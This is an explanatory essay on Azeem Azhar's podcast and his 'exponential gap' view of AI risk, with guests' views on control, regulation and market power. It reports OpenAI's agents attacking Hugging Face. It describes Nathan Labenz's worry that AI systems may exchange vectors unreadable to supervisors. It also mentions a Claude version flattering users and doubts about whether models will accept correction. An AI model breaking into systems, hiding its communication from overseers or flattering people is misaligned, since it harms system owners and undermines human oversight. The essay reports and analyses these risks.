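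Amodei shared Russell's concern about control but was much more hopeful about current methods. He was also running one of the companies in a race he thought was moving too fast, with billions of dollars from investors including Google and Amazon. He founded Anthropic because he thought someone had to build the technology well. Whittaker's remark about ethics and revenue is the obvious reply, and one company's good intentions don't answer it, because competitors can still set the pace.

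### What Altman, Hassabis and Marcus talked about

In the description of Altman's October 2020 episode of the podcast, *How GPT-3 Is Shaping Our AI Future*, the risks listed are economic and political. They include how AGI could reduce inequality or make it worse, and how governance must change as technology companies gain power. The description of *What Future for AI?*, his 2023 episode of the Bloomberg series *Exponentially with Azeem Azhar*, covers politics, education and inequality. Loss of control appears in neither description. By September 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, Altman was telling Axios that progress on "alignment and safety" would set OpenAI's future pace.

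Azhar interviewed Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, in *DeepMind's Journey from Games to Fundamental Science*, also from October 2020. The episode notes cover games, the laboratory's culture and reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and error, but show no sign of a conversation about risk. Hassabis hoped that AI would one day make discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, and in 2024 he shared one for predicting the structure of proteins with AI. In a separate conversation, published by the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), he feared a "race to the bottom" among the leading laboratories and wanted regulation quick enough to keep up with them.

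Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of deep learning, appeared in October 2019. He worried that AI was unreliable and that deep learning widened the gap between big companies and start-ups. He thought researchers would have to move past deep learning to make real advances. He gave the example of young ibexes, which can clamber about on a mountainside soon after birth, suggesting that animals start life with a good deal of built-in knowledge.

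Marcus's prediction has held up less well than his complaint about reliability. Most of the advances since 2019, including the coding ability that Amodei described, have come from deep learning. But Amodei also told the Council on Foreign Relations that making such models reliable was "very difficult", much as Marcus had said.

Other claims about AI's limits also look wrong now. According to the notes to Andrew Ng's interview, also from October 2019, AGI was at least 100 years away. That now looks far too long. In 2026 Altman said he expected OpenAI's Astra model to invent things that matter, and called this "very AGI-like". In May 2021 the journalist Kenneth Cukier and the Oxford professor Viktor Mayer-Schönberger argued that AI lacks human imagination because it has no causal model of the world. However the models work internally, Amodei's 2026 essay reports gains in physics, biology and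 mathematics similar to those in coding.

In June 2021 the security expert Bruce Schneier warned that AI systems would learn to find loopholes in laws and regulations as well as in computer networks. He wanted governments to be able to fix a law quickly once someone had exploited a loophole in it, and he thought AI might help defenders in the long run. The attack on Hugging Face five years later confirmed his warning about networks.

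## What does Azhar himself think about AI risk?

Azhar blames many of the dangers of AI, and of other new technologies, on the exponential gap between technology and institutions. He made the argument in his 2021 book and summarised it in a talk in Cambridge on 10 May 2022. The Minderoo Centre published a transcript of the talk. By "institutions" he meant parliaments and regulators, but also habits, such as whether a family lets teenagers use their phones at dinner.

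### How the exponential gap works

The book covers four groups of technologies: computing and AI, biology, renewable energy, and 3D printing. Azhar told Microsoft (2021) that a technology counts as exponential if it improves by at least 10 percent a year, compounded. Some have improved much faster. Belton, who interviewed him for the investment firm Baillie Gifford, says a transistor cost $150 in 1958 and 15 cents in 1972. That is a fall of about 39 percent a year.

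Azhar said in Cambridge that the main cause is learning. In 1936 Theodore Wright, who studied aircraft production, found that costs fall by a roughly constant proportion each time total output doubles. If costs fell by a hypothetical 20 percent with each doubling, the eighth aircraft would cost about half as much as the first (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Standard parts speed this up by creating bigger markets, and global networks spread what people have learned.

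Institutions also improve, but linearly, according to Wladawsky-Berger's (2022) summary of the argument. For example, a technology might get 10 percent better every year, while the rules for it improve each year by 10 percent of their original level.

| Years | Technology | Rules |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| 20 | 6.7 | 3.0 |
| 30 | 17.4 | 4.0 |

The gap is hardly visible at first and then becomes enormous. These numbers are only an illustration, because there is no unit for how well a parliament is adapting. The straight line is also a simplification, because real institutions tend to stay the same for years and then change quickly after a war or a scandal.

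One of the book's examples is a Turkish military drone. Attacking another country used to mean risking soldiers, which deterred many attackers. Drones and cyberattacks risk much less, so Azhar expects a steady run of small attacks. Households have also become easier targets. He said in Cambridge that anyone who buys a smart light bulb gives an adversary a way into the country's network, while the companies that sell such devices don't have to provide security updates. He proposed a badge of approval for makers that promise them.

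The bulb works as its makers intended, and the danger comes from a missing rule. If AI is like the bulb, then AI risk is mostly a problem for lawmakers and regulators, who are falling behind, according to Tech Brew's *Tech is improving at an exponential rate* (2021). Russell's machine, by contrast, is dangerous even when everyone follows the rules, if its designers gave it the wrong goal. A law can't supply the missing technical solution, but it can stop companies from selling the machine until engineers find one. On that point, Azhar's argument is compatible with Russell's call for certification.

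Gina Neff, who directs the Minderoo Centre, asked Azhar whether the resulting disorder was permanent. He thought it was a period of adjustment. Penguin, his British publisher, was gloomier, writing in its description of the book that society "can only ever adapt" at a slower pace. Calling the disorder a period of adjustment assumes that people survive their mistakes and learn from them. That is a fair assumption for light bulbs and has been for most technologies, but it fails for an existential catastrophe, so people who fear one want the safeguards to come first.

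### Slowing technology or steering it

Someone in the Cambridge audience asked whether the answer was to speed up institutions or slow down technology. Azhar thought slowing technology would be hard. He said that people can't unlearn what they know, and that a country that held back would lose out to competitors. It would also give up large benefits, such as the cuts in carbon emissions that computing and renewable energy have helped Britain make.

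He thought people could still change the direction of technology through their values and the stories they tell. He credited the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg with helping to bring investment into clean energy, and he wanted people to take technology whistleblowers seriously. This was the closest the talk came to discussing a pause on AI, but the question was about technology in general, and ChatGPT would not be released for another six months.

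His first reason is weaker for the most advanced AI than for most technologies, because building it takes huge numbers of chips as well as knowledge. Azhar's own research shows that few companies supply those chips. In a summer 2026 interview, published as Excess Returns' *Full Transcript*, he said that three companies dominate the market for the memory that AI chips need, and that they had sold out a year ahead. Governments that wanted to slow AI could start with these suppliers.

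The point about competitors is stronger. Azhar spent eight days in China in 2026 and met people from about a dozen AI laboratories. He told the economist Paul Krugman (2026), in *Talking With Azeem Azhar*, that these laboratories had built very capable models despite a shortage of computing power. A pause by American companies alone would give them time to catch up.

### Is he a techno-optimist?

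The book's subtitles present accelerating technology differently. In the American subtitle it is "transforming business, politics and society", while in one British subtitle it is "leaving us behind". McKinsey's *Author Talks* gives another British subtitle, about how to bridge the gap between society and technology. Publishers choose subtitles to sell books, so Azhar's own statements are better evidence of his views.

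Some of Azhar's statements sound optimistic. He said in Cambridge that people generally benefit from the core technologies. According to a description published by Business of Software of a talk he gave to software makers, the exponential gap "creates opportunity" and those who harness it will do much better than those who don't.

Azhar warned in Cambridge that the new technologies were not necessarily technologies of peace, and that private companies now set the rules for public debate and even for friendships. He said the common theme was power, a word he had avoided in his book because he didn't want to seem too left-wing. He also told Microsoft that institutions had failed both to shape technology and to adapt to it.

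The label fits, because Azhar believes people can manage technology's problems. But he thought this would take a "systemic overhaul" of institutions, which separates him from the optimists who mainly want governments to keep out of the way.

### AGI and the conversation with Nathan Labenz

In February 2024 Azhar was a guest on The Cognitive Revolution, Nathan Labenz's podcast about AI. In *Looking Up The AI Exponential with Azeem Azhar*, he agreed with Sam Altman that AGI would probably arrive soon but would matter less than people expected, at least at first.

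This follows from his view of institutions. He thinks technology is advancing quickly, but if companies are slow to change, even a very capable machine will take years to affect the economy. His favourite comparison is with electricity. He told Excess Returns that factory owners first hung up light bulbs, then replaced the central steam engine with an electric motor but kept the old belts and pulleys. The big gains came only when Henry Ford and others redesigned the whole production line. Azhar told Krugman that electricity didn't raise productivity until 35 years after the first power station in New York.

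The comparison works for the benefits of AI and for some of its harms, such as job losses, but not for harms that don't require the victim's cooperation. For example, a hospital might take ten years to adopt AI, but someone else's AI agent could steal its patients' records tomorrow.

Labenz raised a danger he calls "the great embedding". A language model turns words into long lists of numbers, called vectors, and works on those. Two AI systems would communicate more efficiently if they exchanged vectors directly instead of writing in English, but a supervisor would see only thousands of numbers instead of readable messages. Labenz thinks AI systems will tend to drift towards this, and that people could lose control of them as a result.

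The published summary doesn't include Azhar's response. Cognitive Revolution's chapter list shows that they discussed the benefits and challenges of communication between bots, so they gave the subject more than a passing mention. They then spent at least half an hour on governance and related matters, including decentralised AI, public trust and the need for checks and balances.

The summary also says that AI will require new governance mechanisms, without naming any. Azhar had been more specific in Cambridge, where he called for institutions that are flexible enough to expect change, resilient when things go wrong, and open to participation by ordinary people. He praised financial regulators that let companies try new products in a restricted setting while the regulators learn about the risks. He also preferred broad principles to technical rules, because non-experts can understand principles.

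A principle of that kind could address Labenz's worry by requiring AI systems that work together to communicate in language a person can read. Companies would be tempted to break it because it would make their systems somewhat less efficient. Azhar's preference for principles makes rules easier to debate, but enforcing this one would still require somebody with the technical skill to check whether companies follow it.

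### What he has said about extinction

In Cambridge, Azhar gave drones, cybercrime and disinformation as examples of danger, but not extinction. Extinction, pausing AI and regulating AI didn't come up in his June 2026 conversation with Krugman. Krugman mostly asked about money and productivity, so their absence is weak evidence of what Azhar believes.

Azhar made a point relevant to AI alignment when he told Krugman that there is no good theory of how to build these models, so the laboratories develop them "almost like in a petri dish" and nudge them into shape. Amodei has made much the same point about growing models. Azhar concluded that a new version can be worse than the old one at some tasks. He had switched from Claude to ChatGPT for a while because one version of Claude flattered him too much to be useful. Someone worried about losing control of AI would draw a more serious conclusion,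 that if developers can't predict whether their next model will flatter people, they can't be sure it will let people correct it.

Azhar tried to calm fears about the economy in two newsletters. Exponential View's *$1 trillion panic* (2026), from February, described "a week of overreactions" after spending on AI frightened investors. Exponential View's *Citrini craze* (2026), from March, used the heading "The billion-dollar overreaction" for the response to the research firm Citrini's speculative scenario of how AI might disrupt the world by 2028.

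His basic position seems to have changed little since the book. In the notes to a 5 December 2025 episode, Azhar still wrote about a widening gap between innovation and institutional change. He does admit to changing his mind on other subjects, and devoted a March 2026 episode to why he had been wrong about Apple's prospects in AI. He announces no similar change about AI risk in any of the episodes listed for 2026.

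### The 2026 episodes

Two episodes in February 2026 were about people's relationship with AI. On 5 February, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, discussed AI that seems conscious even if it isn't. The worry is that people who believe a chatbot can suffer may want to give it rights. One chapter of the episode covers why market forces push companies to make such systems, and another is called "The counterintuitive case for going faster".

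On 25 February Azhar joined a panel on whether people control their AI tools or the tools control them. The other panelists were the law professor Nita Farahany, the cardiologist Eric Topol and the engineer Rohit Krishnan, and Nick Thompson of The Atlantic moderated. Judging by the chapter titles, the danger they discussed most was that people lose skills they hand over to a machine. One chapter was called "Why AI harms are rarer than you'd expect", but it is unclear from the notes who made that argument.

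In one of the solo episodes that followed, on 13 March, Azhar worried that heavy use of AI might be making him a worse thinker. An episode on Nvidia on 25 March had a chapter labelled "AI governance", about who in a company should control the AI budget. In June he explained why AI wasn't raising most companies' profits, and in October he estimated the size of the AI economy. On 2 November he went through the document Anthropic had filed before selling shares to the public. He spent about two and a half minutes of the episode on the company's values and who controls it.

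The live conversation with Noah Smith on 5 November was much closer to the usual debates about AI risk. In the episode notes, Azhar says that Anthropic's finances looked healthy and that he saw no sign of an imminent crash. Smith worried that the company would succeed too well. The notes present the rest as a joint discussion of how one laboratory might take a share of every market and gain more power than any company has had before. Two of the more dramatic chapter titles, "One company could rule them all" and "We summon a djinn", are in quotation marks with no speaker named.

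Azhar had already accepted part of Smith's worry. He told Excess Returns that AI companies might "take your space", meaning their customers' business, as well as some of the profit. He compared them with Amazon, which reporters and courts have examined for using marketplace data to compete with its own sellers. He advised customers to keep records of what they send to an AI supplier and to insist on getting back what the supplier learns from it. These steps might protect a large company with good lawyers, but they wouldn't do much to stop one supplier from becoming more powerful than a government.

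He had also given reasons to doubt that one company would take the whole AI market. He told Krugman in June that using a single model for every task had never made sense to him. He expected companies to use cheap models for simple work and expensive ones for hard problems, much as airlines sell different classes of seat. He also expected freely available models to keep pressure on prices.

Recursive self-improvement, which he and Smith discussed in connection with Google and OpenAI, is the main threat to that forecast. In an ordinary market, competitors copy the leader and catch up. But if the best model also does the most to build its successor, the leader may pull further ahead with each generation. The exponential gap would widen too, since regulators would have less time between models.

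They also discussed AI that makes scientific discoveries no human can explain. In the notes Azhar asks what would then be left for people to understand. Such discoveries also pose a safety problem similar to Labenz's. A person who can't follow the reasoning behind a new drug or material has to rely on tests, which only find the problems somebody thought to look for.

### The agents that broke into other systems

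Azhar has plenty of experience with AI agents. His own, R. Mini Arnold, is named partly after Arnold Schwarzenegger's good Terminator. It can browse the web and has access to his calendar and information about his investments. He told Krugman that it was sublime when it worked but "incredibly brittle", and that something broke every four or five days.

The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was therefore an obvious subject for him. On 1 September, Kahn (2026), Fortune's AI editor, argued in *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face should be ringing alarm bells* that every company should rethink how it secures its agents, which is advice for the managers Azhar addresses. The podcast was on its long break then, and neither the attack nor any similar one appears in the notes to the three episodes since. But the notes leave a lot out, and Azhar also writes a weekly newsletter,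 so he may well have discussed the attack without giving it an episode.

### Do his business interests shape the show?

Azhar has commercial interests in AI beyond his investments in start-ups. An undated biography on Google Play says that Amazon and Microsoft have bought companies he founded or backed, and that he is a senior adviser at the consulting firm PwC. In his newsletters, he offers briefings on AI to boards and leadership teams, and his company publishes an investment newsletter about AI. In 2022 he also held a position that counterbalanced these interests, on the board of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of data and AI on society.

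He is open about most of this, and his interests haven't made him uncritical. He told Krugman that he had spoken to executives from 30 finance companies in New York, all of whom planned to spend more on AI, although none could point to an improvement of even 0.1 percent in their business. He also said the quality of the funding behind the AI boom was getting worse. But investors and managers want to hear this kind of criticism, because it helps them avoid losing money. It is weak evidence of whether he would tell them something that made AI look dangerous to everyone else.

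Azhar says he focuses on the AI economy because there is little good data about it. He told Excess Returns that official statistics will come too late for people who have to make decisions now, so his team tries to provide "a bit more light" in the meantime. His book suggests another reason. If slow institutions are the problem, then helping companies adapt is part of the solution, and a show about AI adoption also addresses risk.

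Both explanations predict many episodes about companies, so those episodes aren't evidence for one over the other. Coverage of public institutions is a better test. The exponential gap is at least as much about courts, regulators and parliaments as about companies, but public institutions are less likely to pay for a briefing or invest in a start-up. In earlier years Azhar interviewed Tony Blair and Kersti Kaljulaid about government. None of the guests named in the episodes listed for 2026 was a regulator, a judge or a serving politician, although his report from the World Economic Forum in January covered politics. In 2026, then, the show covered the exponential gap mostly from the side of the companies trying to keep up. This doesn't prove that money guides Azhar's choices, since he may find companies more interesting.
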